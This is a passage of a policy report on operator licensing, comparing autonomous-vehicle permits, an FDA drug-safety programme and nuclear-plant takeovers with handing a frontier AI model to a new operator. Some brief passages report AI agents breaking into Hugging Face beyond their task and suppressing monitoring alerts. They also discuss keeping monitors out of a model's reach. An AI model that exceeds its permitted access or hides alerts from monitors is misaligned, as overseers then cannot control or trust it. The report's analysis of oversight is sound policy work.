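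Passenger services got an earlier start. In April 2026 ministers laid regulations for driverless passenger permits before Parliament, as the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced. The permits form part of a pilot that relies on older vehicle laws until the full scheme is ready. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* sets out the approvals that a company needs:

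- a listing of the vehicle as capable of safely driving itself, under a law of 2018;
- a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running;
- a passenger permit, if the vehicle carries paying passengers.

The operator licence does not exist yet, but the pilot already includes a version of the operator test alongside its requirements for the car. To get a special order, a company must show that it has effective systems for detecting and responding to problems during journeys. To get the permit, it must show good repute, sound finances and the competence to run the service, and submit plans for operations, safety and incidents.

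A service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for that consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safeguarding and dealings with the emergency services. Andy Lord, the authority's commissioner, has indicated that no autonomous vehicle now operating in the UK meets London's requirements.

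Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but on private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported the next day that the driverless permit route was still unused. Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. The driver keeps their hands off the wheel unless they need to intervene. To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must do without this close supervision.

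The Law Commissions began consulting on driverless vehicles in November 2018, and the government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, almost nine years later, even though the technology's purpose is fairly settled. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an AI regulator would probably have to begin as the British pilot did, with existing powers and conditions set case by case.

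### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's law on autonomous driving came earlier, taking effect on 28 July 2021. It allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas, provided that a natural person (a human being, not a company) exercises "technical supervision" and can intervene in an emergency, according to the law firm Luther's newsletter, *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. British law puts the equivalent duties on a licensed operator, which can be a company.

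An earlier German reform kept the role of driver. Under the Road Traffic Act, as published by Haufe, anyone who switches on a highly or fully automated driving function still counts as the driver, even when not steering by hand. The 2021 law requires no driver and gives the technical supervisor narrower powers.

Section 1d of the Road Traffic Act defines the supervisor as the person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is running and can approve driving manoeuvres for it. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, the vehicle stops and proposes crossing the line. The supervisor checks the data the vehicle sends and approves the manoeuvre if it would not endanger anyone. The vehicle then carries out the manoeuvre without the supervisor steering it.

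Section 1f also requires the supervisor to deactivate the driving function as soon as the vehicle signals that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle makes an emergency stop. Most of this work begins with a signal from the vehicle, so one person can presumably supervise several vehicles at once. It also means the supervisor depends on the vehicle to detect its own problems.

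The law provides for a "risk-minimal state", in which the vehicle stops in the safest possible place, either automatically or when the supervisor prompts it, according to the definition that a Bundestag committee recommended. The supervisor can stop the vehicle without understanding why the software failed.

The vehicle's keeper, roughly its registered owner, is responsible for much of the remaining work. The Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), the regulation implementing the law, covers the approval of vehicles and operating areas and sets duties for the manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor. It requires a full inspection every 90 days and an extended check before departure that includes a test drive.

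Companies find some of these requirements excessive. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, argues that the fixed 90-day inspection is disproportionate because autonomous vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults. It objects to the compulsory test drive for the same reason. Bitkom has a point about cost, but self-diagnosis cannot reveal a fault in the diagnostic system, and the supervisor already relies on that system between inspections.

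The duties also limit who can own such a vehicle. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that a private person who wanted a driverless car for their own use could hardly meet them. In its bill, as printed by the Bundestag, the government had already said it expected no private citizens to keep these vehicles in the foreseeable future. A qualified-operator rule can thus restrict a market to organisations big enough to employ qualified people.

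### Medicines that only certified clinics may give

For most American medicines, a doctor writes a prescription, a pharmacy fills it and the patient takes the drug at home. For the few drugs that are too dangerous for that, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the drug's manufacturer must run.

The strictest programmes control who handles the drug. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can require that prescribers have special training or certification, that only certified pharmacies or clinics supply the drug, that patients receive it only in places such as hospitals, or that someone monitor each patient. The FDA may impose these conditions only if the drug is so harmful that the agency could not otherwise approve it or leave it on sale. The conditions must not burden patients more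 than the risk justifies, and the FDA must pay particular attention to patients who live far from a clinic.

#### Olanzapine from enrolment to release

Zyprexa Relprevv is a long-acting form of the antipsychotic olanzapine. A healthcare professional injects it into the buttock every two to four weeks to treat schizophrenia. Occasionally the drug enters the bloodstream much too quickly, and the patient becomes delirious or heavily sedated, sometimes to the point of coma. Doctors call this post-injection delirium/sedation syndrome.

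The current conditions appear in the FDA's *ZYPREXA RELPREVV (olanzapine) For Extended Release Injectable Suspension*, the prescribing information as revised in May 2026. They work as follows:

1. The prescriber, the clinic, the pharmacy and the patient all enrol in the programme. The pharmacy may not hand the drug to the patient.
2. The clinic must be a certified healthcare setting with ready access to emergency services.
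3. The prescriber first checks that the patient tolerates olanzapine tablets.
4. On the day, staff confirm that somebody will accompany the patient afterwards. If they cannot confirm this, they do not give the injection.
5. After the injection, a healthcare professional continuously observes the patient at the clinic for at least three hours.
6. Before letting the patient go, the professional confirms that they are alert, oriented and free of symptoms.
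7. The patient leaves with the companion and should not drive or operate heavy machinery for the rest of the day.

If staff suspect the syndrome, they must arrange close monitoring in a facility that can resuscitate the patient.

These steps fit the known pattern of risk, which is highest in the first hour. Most cases begin within three hours. A few begin later, and the companion and the driving ban help protect those patients. Nobody knows exactly how the drug gets into the bloodstream, so clinicians cannot identify vulnerable patients in advance and have to watch everyone.

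The syndrome followed fewer than 1 in 1,000 injections in clinical studies, so clinics can expect to provide more than 3,000 hours of observation for each case. A patient who has an injection every two weeks spends about 78 hours a year under observation. But the risk is the same at each injection, so it accumulates. About 2% of patients had an episode over periods of up to 46 months. Most of them went to hospital and several needed help to breathe, but all had largely recovered within 72 hours.

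Three hours of observation cannot catch a reaction that starts days later. The clinical trials had recorded no deaths from the syndrome, according to the FDA, but the agency later investigated two patients who died three to four days after correctly dosed injections, with high levels of the drug in their blood. The levels might have risen after death, but the agency could not rule out a delayed reaction. Pharmacy Times' *FDA investigation into schizophrenia drug deemed inconclusive* reports that the agency left the conditions unchanged. Observing patients long enough to catch a delayed reaction would mean admitting every one of them to hospital.

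Of the three schemes, this one keeps the manufacturer furthest from where harm could occur. The manufacturer runs the enrolment programme, but a clinic employs the person who watches the patient. That person knows which symptoms to look for and has somewhere to send a patient who shows them.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A regulator knows where an automated vehicle in Britain or Germany will drive, or which illness an olanzapine injection will treat, so it can work out what the operator needs to know. A general-purpose AI model has no defined task. The same model may write software, advise a patient and test a company's defences, and no single qualification would prepare an operator for all of that.

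A regulator could narrow its work by approving uses instead of models. It might let a hospital use a model to summarise patient records, with a trained clinician checking the results, and require a separate approval before the same model could run as an agent with internet access. This would suit customers with settled needs. It would be harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own methods, because the agent may go outside the approved bounds while doing the approved task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 even though their task was well defined.

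Finding trained staff is a smaller problem, since AI companies and outside evaluators already employ people who know how to run and test models. It is harder to decide what operators should be trained to notice. The olanzapine label lists the symptoms of an overdose, and a sedated patient cannot hide them from a nurse. AI operators can watch for some comparable signs, such as an unexpected network connection or a request for new credentials. But OpenAI has admitted that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts, so an operator's monitoring tools would have to be kept somewhere the model cannot access.

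An operator also needs a safe fallback when a system fails. In Germany, a supervisor can stop an automated vehicle in a safe place, and a clinic can keep a patient under observation until they are alert. Shutting down an AI model does not recover stolen data or stop copies on other people's servers, and it may cut off customers who depend on the service. Returning customers to an older, less capable version might be a better equivalent of stopping the vehicle, if the operator has kept one ready and knows that it does not have the same fault.

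A safe state is easiest to define for a developer's own tests. No customer depends on a model under test, so the operator can cut its network connection and stop it with little harm to anyone else. The task is also narrower, and the people running the test can specify beforehand what the model may access. A regulator borrowing from these schemes would do well to start with a rule that developers may run dangerous tests only under a qualified operator who can stop them. The British Act would let the developer be that operator, but the olanzapine programme is an example of how to give the job to somebody else.

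## Replacing the operator of a failing utility or nuclear plant

If the organisation running a water system, power plant or nuclear reactor fails, somebody else may have to take over while the plant is still running or still dangerous. A city cannot easily get its water or electricity from another supplier, and a damaged reactor needs people to cool it even when it produces no power. By contrast, a clinic that cannot meet the conditions for olanzapine injections can stop giving them, because its patients can go elsewhere.

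The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the legal power to take over a reactor, but the replacements described below happened in other ways, mostly through agreements that owners signed under pressure.

### The power to take over a reactor

Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act dates from 1954. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, it works as follows:

1. The NRC revokes the operator's licence.
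2. It finds that "the public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running. The needs of the government's own nuclear production programme are an alternative reason.
3. It consults the state or federal agency with jurisdiction, such as the state's electricity regulator.
4. It orders a takeover, which lasts as long as the NRC thinks necessary or until a new operating licence takes effect.
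5. The owner receives just compensation for the use of the plant.

The section does not say who would run the reactor. The NRC inspects reactors but does not operate them, so it would presumably have to hire an operator.

According to the U.S. Code, the grounds for revoking a licence under Section 186 include a false statement in the application, a breach of the licence terms, and any condition that would have justified refusing the licence. This last ground could allow a takeover when an operator is found unfit. The NRC must find an applicant technically qualified before it issues a licence, so an operator that later lost its competent engineers could lose its licence. Anyone whose interests were affected could ask for a hearing on the revocation and on the compensation.

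In cases of extreme importance to national defence or to public health and safety, section 186 says the NRC may enter a plant and operate it before the usual administrative procedures, including hearings. Again, it must pay for the use of the plant. Under section 108, the NRC can also order a licensed plant to operate during a war or national emergency that Congress has declared.

The NRC (1989) said in a written answer that it had never used any of these powers. Congress had not funded the compensation. The NRC did not use the powers at Fort Calhoun in 2012, where the owner kept its licence throughout.

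### Planning for a takeover at Three Mile Island

The NRC had to seriously consider a takeover after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident badly damaged the site's second reactor, and the operator, Metropolitan Edison, faced a cleanup it might not be able to afford. A year later, the state's utility regulator asked what the NRC would do if the company failed financially.

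John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, replied in a letter that financial failure would be grounds for revoking the licence immediately (NRC, 1980). The agency could then enter the plant and do whatever public safety required, including repairs and decontamination. But Ahearne warned that the NRC had no funds for this, and that Congress and the administration could not be expected to settle the question quickly. If the company went bankrupt, he expected a court to immediately appoint a receiver or trustee, who would take over the company's duties as licensee. The NRC would supervise the work through that person.

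NRC staff found it hard to see how even a large federal agency could supply a full cleanup workforce from its own employees, according to *Potential Impact of Licensee Default on Cleanup of TMI-2* (1980). About 1,250 people were working on the cleanup, and the staff expected that number to reach as many as 2,500. Just keeping the damaged reactor stable would take 100 to 150.

An agency could hire contractors instead, and would then need only 50 to 75 of its own managers at the site. The possible contractors included former employees of Metropolitan Edison and its parent company, so a takeover might have left many of the same people doing the same jobs under different managers. That would make sense if the company had simply run out of money, but would be less reassuring if the workforce had caused the problem.

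The timing of the handover would also matter. Each major step in the cleanup depended on information from the one before, so nobody could plan the whole job in advance. A new operator that took over halfway through a step would need enough people to finish it, because abandoning certain steps could undo earlier work.

The staff assumed that the cleanup would cost $900 million and that insurance would cover $300 million of it. If customers paid the remaining $600 million over five years, Metropolitan Edison's average price would rise by about 18%, from 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to just under 5 cents. Pennsylvania's regulator had already declared that the shareholders or the federal government should pay, not the customers. A new operator taking over the reactor would also have taken on this dispute.

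Congress could have set money aside in case the company defaulted, but the staff feared this would look like an invitation for the federal government to take on more of the cleanup. Any reserve fund for failed operators could create the same problem, since a company and its creditors may try less hard to avoid failure if someone else has already agreed to pay for it.

The study's view of the law was also more cautious than Ahearne's. It concluded that existing law clearly authorised the NRC to take over the cleanup itself only where the danger to public health and safety was extreme. Such a takeover would have been unprecedented, and the staff treated it as a last resort.

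The NRC supervised the cleanup under the plant's existing licence. *Task V.E*, the NRC's later review of legislation that the accident might require, says that orders and licence amendments gave the agency enough flexibility. It also records a proposal for an industry-wide consortium to run the reactors of utilities that could not meet the stricter demands after the accident. The NRC never asked Congress for the legislation that the consortium would have needed.

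The consortium would have addressed the greatest weakness of section 188, which gives the NRC authority over a plant but no workforce to run it. An organisation that already ran reactors could have sent experienced managers within days. Keeping such people available for emergencies would have been expensive unless they ran other reactors in the meantime.

### Receivers and court-appointed managers

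Ahearne expected the solution to be a receiver, a person whom a court puts in charge of someone else's property or business. Courts can appoint receivers or similar managers for failing water systems. The owner usually keeps its pipes and treatment works, while the manager runs them and answers to the judge.

This approach avoids some of the problems with section 188. The regulator does not have to become an operator, and customers can keep paying for the service through their bills. If the owner and the manager disagree, a judge who is already involved can settle the dispute.

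The most prominent recent American example is Jackson, Mississippi. In 2022 a federal court appointed a manager to run the city's drinking-water system after the supply broke down. The city remained the owner, while the manager took charge of operations and repairs. Under heavy pressure, the city agreed to the terms of the appointment with the US Justice Department rather than fight it to a final judgment.

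A court can give a manager authority over an impoverished system, but the system will still be short of money. The Three Mile Island study raised a similar concern about bankruptcy, because nobody could predict how much of the company's money would go to the cleanup rather than to its creditors. Congress provided federal money for repairs in Jackson, but the NRC had no such money in 1980.

### Fort Calhoun

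Fort Calhoun was a small nuclear plant on the Missouri River, 19 miles north of Omaha, Nebraska. Its owner, the Omaha Public Power District (OPPD), shut it down in April 2011 for routine refueling. The Missouri then flooded the area from June to September, and the plant stayed shut for more than two and a half years.

#### What failed

On 7 June, with the river rising, a fire started in the plant's electrical equipment. Workers had installed a replacement circuit breaker about 18 months earlier. According to the NRC's history of the case, the breaker's connections overheated because they were coated in hardened grease and its parts were poorly aligned.

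A reactor has duplicate safety systems so that one can work if the other fails. At Fort Calhoun, soot and smoke from a fire in one system got past a barrier and tripped a breaker in the other. The used fuel pool lost cooling for about 90 minutes. The water warmed by only 3°F, and the plant restored enough power to end the alert within four hours. Even so, the NRC gave the fire a red rating, its most serious, because a single fault had disabled equipment in both systems.

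Besides the fire, OPPD's *Integrated Report to Support Restart of Fort Calhoun Station and Post-Restart Commitments* (2013) lists a yellow finding on flooding, a white finding on a failed component in the system that shuts down the reactor, and security failings. OPPD had to rebuild its system for finding and correcting faults. By early 2012, its staff had drawn up several recovery plans with little coordination. These problems look mainly like a lack of competence.

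In December 2011 the NRC moved the plant to its special oversight process, and OPPD could not restart the reactor until an NRC panel approved.

#### Who chose the new operator

OPPD hired Exelon, then the owner of a large fleet of American reactors, as an adviser in January 2012. In August the two signed a 20-year agreement for Exelon to run the plant. This kind of arrangement was new for Exelon, although the owner of Cooper, another Nebraska plant, had already hired the power company Entergy to operate it.

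After the vote to hire Exelon, news reports quoted an OPPD board member who thought the plant could not restart without outside management. The NRC (2012) responded publicly that it did not suggest whom a plant should hire, fire or replace, and that OPPD's managers had told it about their plans only as a courtesy. It said that how an operator met the requirements was "left completely in their own hands".

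Both accounts can be true. The NRC did not order the change, and no document shows that it asked for Exelon, but OPPD was paying for a reactor that earned nothing, and only the NRC could let it restart. The restart conditions in the NRC's June 2012 letter were based on commitments OPPD had made in discussions with the agency, so the special oversight did not rest on an order to change operator either. Fort Calhoun therefore shows an owner agreeing to a new operator under pressure, but it does not show what happens when a regulator imposes one.

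#### What Exelon took over and what OPPD kept

Exelon took over daily operations and brought its management model, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as a detailed guide to every aspect of running a nuclear plant safely. The staff was a mix of OPPD and Exelon employees. Fort Calhoun also adopted the planning system that Exelon used across its fleet to track weaknesses and repairs.

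OPPD kept the plant and the NRC licence. It also kept its own safety review board and an oversight department, so it could check Exelon's work.

OPPD kept the final say. A licence transfer needs the NRC's consent, so the agency had to decide whether the Exelon contract amounted to one. The test in *Fort Calhoun Station, Unit No. 1*, an NRC letter to OPPD (Wilkins, 2013), is whether the new company can make a decision that the licence holder cannot change, overrule or reverse. The NRC found that Exelon could not, so no transfer had taken place.

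This arrangement helped OPPD obtain expertise without a licence transfer. It would be a weak remedy for an owner with bad incentives, who could still overrule an operator that wanted to stop. Under the definitions used for AI systems, Exelon did the daily work of an external operator but lacked the independent power to shut the system down that an external operator would have.

The NRC was also slow. It asked for the full contract in January 2013, about five months after the signing, and finished its review in September, when Exelon had been running the plant for more than a year. A regulator that relies on private agreements would do better to see the contract before the new operator starts work, particularly if the division of authority is part of the safety case.

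#### Restart and closure

On 17 December 2013 the NRC (2013) announced that Fort Calhoun was ready to restart. NRC staff had spent more than 23,000 hours on inspections and evaluations, about 11 or 12 years of full-time work for one person, and had reviewed more than 450 restart items. Five inspectors covered the restart around the clock. The plant returned to ordinary oversight on 30 March 2015, about two and a half years after Exelon took charge.

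These are good results, and the evidence for them includes the NRC's own inspections as well as what OPPD and Exelon reported. But with only one plant and nothing to compare it to, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to Exelon. OPPD had already begun repairs, Exelon had been advising it for months before taking over, and the NRC would not have allowed a restart without the improvements. OPPD might have made them alone, more slowly.

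The plant then ran for less than three years. OPPD's board voted in June 2016 to close it. *OPPD board votes to cease operations at nuclear plant* (Baker, 2016) reports that the decision would spare customers a general rate increase until after 2021. An outside firm had estimated that closing the plant and changing the mix of power sources would save $735 million to $994 million over 20 years. World Nuclear News' *Final shutdown for Fort Calhoun* reports that OPPD blamed market conditions, including cheap natural gas and lower energy use.

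The reactor shut down permanently on 24 October. At 478 megawatts, it was the smallest active nuclear plant in the country, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Fort Calhoun becomes fifth U.S. nuclear plant to retire* (2016). Exelon could improve how the plant ran, but it could not change the reactor's size or the price of gas. A regulator considering a new operator should ask early whether the system will be worth running once it is safe, since the recovery may cost more than the remaining years of service are worth.

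### LUMA Energy in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico also separated the ownership of its electricity grid from its operation. The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, a public corporation, was bankrupt, and Hurricane Maria had wrecked much of its grid in 2017. In 2021 LUMA Energy, a private company, took over running the network that carries electricity from power stations to customers, while the authority remained the owner.

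As at Fort Calhoun, the new operator took over under a contract. The government chose LUMA after the authority's debts and the poor condition of the grid created pressure for a change. No regulator forced the change by finding the authority unfit.

The government has since tried to end LUMA's contract. The dispute is hard to resolve quickly because the island cannot switch off its grid while it looks for a third operator. Whoever takes over will need LUMA's records and probably many of its staff, so a contract for an outside operator should specify how that operator will leave.

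It is also hard to judge LUMA by the number of blackouts alone. LUMA inherited a damaged network and did not take over the power stations, and a shortage of generation can cut off customers even if the wires are working. A fair assessment would separate grid faults from power station faults and compare LUMA's results with the state of the network when it arrived.

### Reactors that utilities sold to specialised companies

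Individual cases cannot show whether a new operator usually helps. The best larger body of evidence comes from American reactors that were sold for reasons other than poor operation. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. These companies sell electricity at market prices, while a traditional utility charges prices that a state regulator sets. Some buyers assembled large fleets, and by about 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity.

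#### Output

Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in the reactors' operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter.

The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) describes data on individual reactors over 40 years, including the periods before, during and after the market changes. Researchers can use this long record to compare a reactor with its own past rather than rely on comparing good plants with bad ones.

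The digest gives the improvement as 10 percentage points, which is slightly more than the 10% in the published paper, and the paper's figure is safer to use. For a reactor producing 80% of its maximum, a 10% improvement would raise output to 88%, while an improvement of 10 percentage points would raise it to 90%.

In their 2011 working paper, Davis and Wolfram valued the extra efficiency at about $2.5 billion a year and calculated that it avoided almost 40 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. A large company may be able to shorten outages by moving experienced crews between reactors, which a utility with a single plant cannot do. But skipping maintenance could also shorten outages, so the increase in output does not by itself show that the new owners ran the reactors well.

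#### Safety

Policymakers had worried about this when utilities sold the reactors. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested the concern with several measures of safety. She used difference-in-differences, which takes the change at the reactors that utilities sold and subtracts the change over the same period at the reactors they kept. This should remove the effect of any industry-wide improvement in safety, such as one caused by new NRC rules.

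Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation, while the reactors also generated more electricity. In a more cautious summary for a wider audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she says that safety did not decline and may have improved. She suggests this is because managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A reactor that has to shut down after an incident has no electricity to sell.

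The cautious version seems better to rely on. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, so researchers must judge safety by smaller, more frequent events. A company could get better at preventing those events without becoming less likely to have a catastrophe. The method also assumes that the reactors in both groups would have followed similar paths without the sales, which could be wrong if buyers preferred plants that were already about to improve.

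#### Why a forced replacement might turn out differently

The studies suggest that a specialised company can take over a complicated and dangerous machine without making it less safe. But the sales differed from a forced replacement in several ways that probably made success easier.

The buyers could inspect a reactor before deciding whether to buy it, and could lower their price to allow for its faults. In an emergency, a replacement operator takes over whichever plant has failed, and may have little time to assess how serious its problems are. A seller also has reason to cooperate until the sale is complete, while an organisation that has just lost its licence may be preparing to challenge the decision in court.

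The buyers became owners as well as operators, so they kept the income from every extra day a reactor ran. Hausman's explanation depends on that income. Exelon never owned Fort Calhoun, and an operator on a fixed fee might lose nothing from a long outage, or even earn more if its contract paid it for the repair work. Linking the fee to performance can copy some of an owner's incentives, but somebody then has to choose the right measure.

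The sales also brought in a new company, a new owner, market prices and often a larger fleet at about the same time. A regulator therefore cannot infer from their combined effect what changing the operator alone would achieve. If most of the improvement came from market prices, replacing the operator of a price-regulated plant would do much less.

Failing plants often improve no matter who runs them. A regulator steps in when a plant's performance is at its worst, and the new managers arrive at the same time as the regulator's inspectors and the owner's emergency spending. To measure the new operator's effect, researchers would have to compare failing plants that changed operators with equally troubled plants that did not. Such cases are rare in the nuclear industry, and an AI regulator would have even fewer to learn from.

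## Handing an AI model to another operator

An AI model is a set of files that several organisations can hold at once, unlike a power station, which stays in one place when its operator changes. No regulator appears to have transferred a frontier model against its developer's wishes, so nobody knows how well a forced handover would work. The closest existing arrangement is commercial hosting, in which a cloud company or partner hosts a model on its own computers while the developer decides how it runs.

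In a forced handover, the new operator would need the model's weights, a secure place to run them, the software that turns them into a service, the record of past incidents, people who know the model's faults, and customers' trust.

### The steps of a handover

#### Custody of the weights

The weights are the easiest part to move. An operator can copy the files and confirm that nothing has changed by comparing the copy's digital fingerprint with the original's. It can do this without understanding the model, and a court could order the developer to allow it.

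It is harder to make sure that the developer has stopped running the model. Copies may remain in backups, on test machines, and with cloud providers and business partners. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises developers to keep full records of who can use a model and where it runs. A regulator with those records could decide which copies to delete and which to seal. Without them, it would have to take the developer's word, so this step needs the developer's cooperation, unlike copying the model.

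Opponents of a handover can reply that a second copy of the model gives thieves a second place to attack, and the evidence supports them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report for the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the kinds of access that outside evaluators might receive and classes permission to read a model's weights as a high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. An operator would need at least as much access as an evaluator, and for longer. The operator could correct most mistakes made during a handover, but no one could undo a theft of the weights.

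The reply is weaker if the developer's own site is insecure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent determined states from stealing weights. A site under government protection might therefore be safer than the developer's. If the developer's site is secure, the best way to avoid a second copy is to leave the weights there and put the operator in charge of the site.

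#### Secure computing

Running a frontier model requires a large cluster of specialised chips, which few organisations have spare. The new operator could instead take over the developer's cloud accounts, but would then need both the developer and the cloud company to cooperate.

The developer may also have promised to pay for those computers for years. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams. Anthropic would therefore owe roughly $414 billion even if another operator ran its models. A handover order would have to settle who may use this capacity, or the developer could be paying for idle machines while the new operator looked for others.

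When a new operator takes over an existing site, the developer's engineers still know its passwords, access keys and back routes. Hurel and colleagues describe access to the computing infrastructure as "hardest to detect and revoke". The new operator would have to replace every credential on the day it took control, and somebody would have to check that the old ones no longer worked.

Some controls the report recommends for evaluators would also suit an operator. Credentials can expire automatically, and a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware, can let an operator use the weights without being able to read or export them. The developer's engineers would probably have to help set this up, since moving a large model into an unfamiliar environment can slow it down or break it.

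#### Serving and monitoring software

Customers use the weights only through the developer's software, which divides the model's work among many chips, adds standing instructions to each request, blocks dangerous answers and records what happens. Two companies could run identical weights with different software and offer services with very different risks.

If the operator replaces this software, it may therefore be running a system that nobody has tested. Hurel and colleagues warn that tampering with the serving software can change how a model behaves, and an honest mistake could presumably do the same. For example, a missing filter might let through instructions for a weapon, and a filter that is too strict might block a hospital's ordinary requests.

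Monitoring is even harder to transfer. Staff learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too easily, and they miss real incidents if it goes off too rarely. O'Brien and colleagues say that security analysts have to set alarms with the developers and users who know the application. An operator that received only the software would not know why the alarms were set as they were.

One solution would be a period of parallel running, in which the developer kept serving customers while the operator watched the same traffic, and the two compared which alarms each raised. This would take weeks of close cooperation, and a regulator could hardly allow it if the developer's service was too dangerous to continue.

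#### Incident records

The operator needs to know what has gone wrong before, including minor failures the developer never had to report, and which repairs failed. Otherwise it might remove a restriction that looks pointless but was added because of an old accident.

A regulator can order a developer to hand over its records but cannot easily tell which ones are missing. The developer's lawyers may also resist disclosure. OpenAI's account of its lost agents became evidence in California's lawsuit, and a company facing such a case has reason to disclose as little as possible. A law could help by limiting how courts may use records that a developer prepares for a handover, but that limit would also make it harder for victims to prove their claims.

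The records also need protection. Test results describe a model's weaknesses and defences, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing them as high. Logs of customers' requests may contain medical or commercial secrets that the customers never agreed to share with a new company.

#### Staff who know the model's faults

Some of the knowledge an operator needs has never been written down. For example, an engineer may recognise that one odd answer from a model is harmless and another is the start of a serious failure. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, discusses this tacit knowledge as one of the obstacles a government might face in taking over a laboratory by force.

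A regulator can compel a company to surrender documents, but its employees can still resign. The new operator would have to persuade them to stay, perhaps with bonuses or temporary contracts. At Three Mile Island, planners expected a replacement organisation to rehire some of the original operator's staff. A new AI operator would probably do the same, and would have to judge which employees had caused the problem.

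The number of people who understand a model may also be shrinking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers are delegating research to AI agents, along with safety assessments and decisions about releasing models. The paper uses "Handoff" to mean this delegation, not a change of operator. But if agents have done the safety testing, fewer employees can explain the results to a new operator, which might have to rely on agents built by the developer it was replacing.

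#### Customers who depend on the model

Customers' software sends requests to a particular address in a particular format. If the new operator keeps both unchanged, most customers may not notice the handover, but the developer usually owns the address. Customers may also use adapted versions of the model and have contracts with the developer that do not mention a replacement operator.

The operator therefore needs a customer list that shows who would be harmed if the service failed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first and agreeing on fallback systems with them. The developer can supply the list, but only the customers know exactly how they use the model. Some may refuse to deal with the new operator, especially if it belongs to a foreign government.

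Customers currently have little protection against losing access to a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which reviews the export control directive that took Anthropic's models offline, concludes that an administrative order can withdraw a model offered through a commercial interface at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy under the customer's contract. A handover could spare customers that interruption, but only if the new operator was ready before the order came.

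### Proposals for a body that could take over

Shahar Avin's *AI Regulation*, written in about 2023, makes the clearest early proposal. It follows a model from before training until some years after its release. The developer first gets a period of exclusive use, like a patent on a new medicine. An outside auditor then assesses the model's risks based on experience with it. If the model seems safe, it is released openly. If it seems dangerous, a national body or international consortium takes ownership of it "for safe operation".

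The blueprint lists what each stage would need, and marks bodies ready to own and operate dangerous models as "Not Started". The plan would not penalise an unfit developer, because the transfer happens when the exclusive period ends, regardless of how the developer has behaved. It is also poorly suited to an emergency. If tests before release show that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the developer would stop work on it under Avin's plan. The consortium would receive only models that had already been in use for years, and most of them would probably be obsolete by then.

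Later proposals have kept the idea of shared public and private development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States. A partnership that developed its own models might acquire the staff and computers to run another developer's models, but it would be a large institution to build only for running other developers' models.

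Governments still don't have enough people to examine AI models, which is easier than running them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute says the requirement would not be effective unless the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. An agency that could not finish its tests on time could not take over a live service. Rival developers might take it over instead, and they have the staff, but they also have a commercial interest in the result.

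### Public ownership and partial state control

Some people want the state to own all or part of the AI companies, but the same engineers might still run the same models with the same faults.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed public ownership of the two companies if they fail as businesses. Each company would be divided in two. One part would develop models, like a national laboratory, and the other would run the computers, like a public water or electricity company. That division could make it easier to change operators later, because the organisation serving the model would already be separate from the one building it.

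Their plan is less helpful on staffing. It would match pay to civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. This might be fair to taxpayers, but the employees who left could take with them the knowledge most needed for a handover.

Others argue for nationalization because AI is dangerous. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. His argument bears more directly on safety, but the government would still need to find a competent operator or decide to shut the model down.

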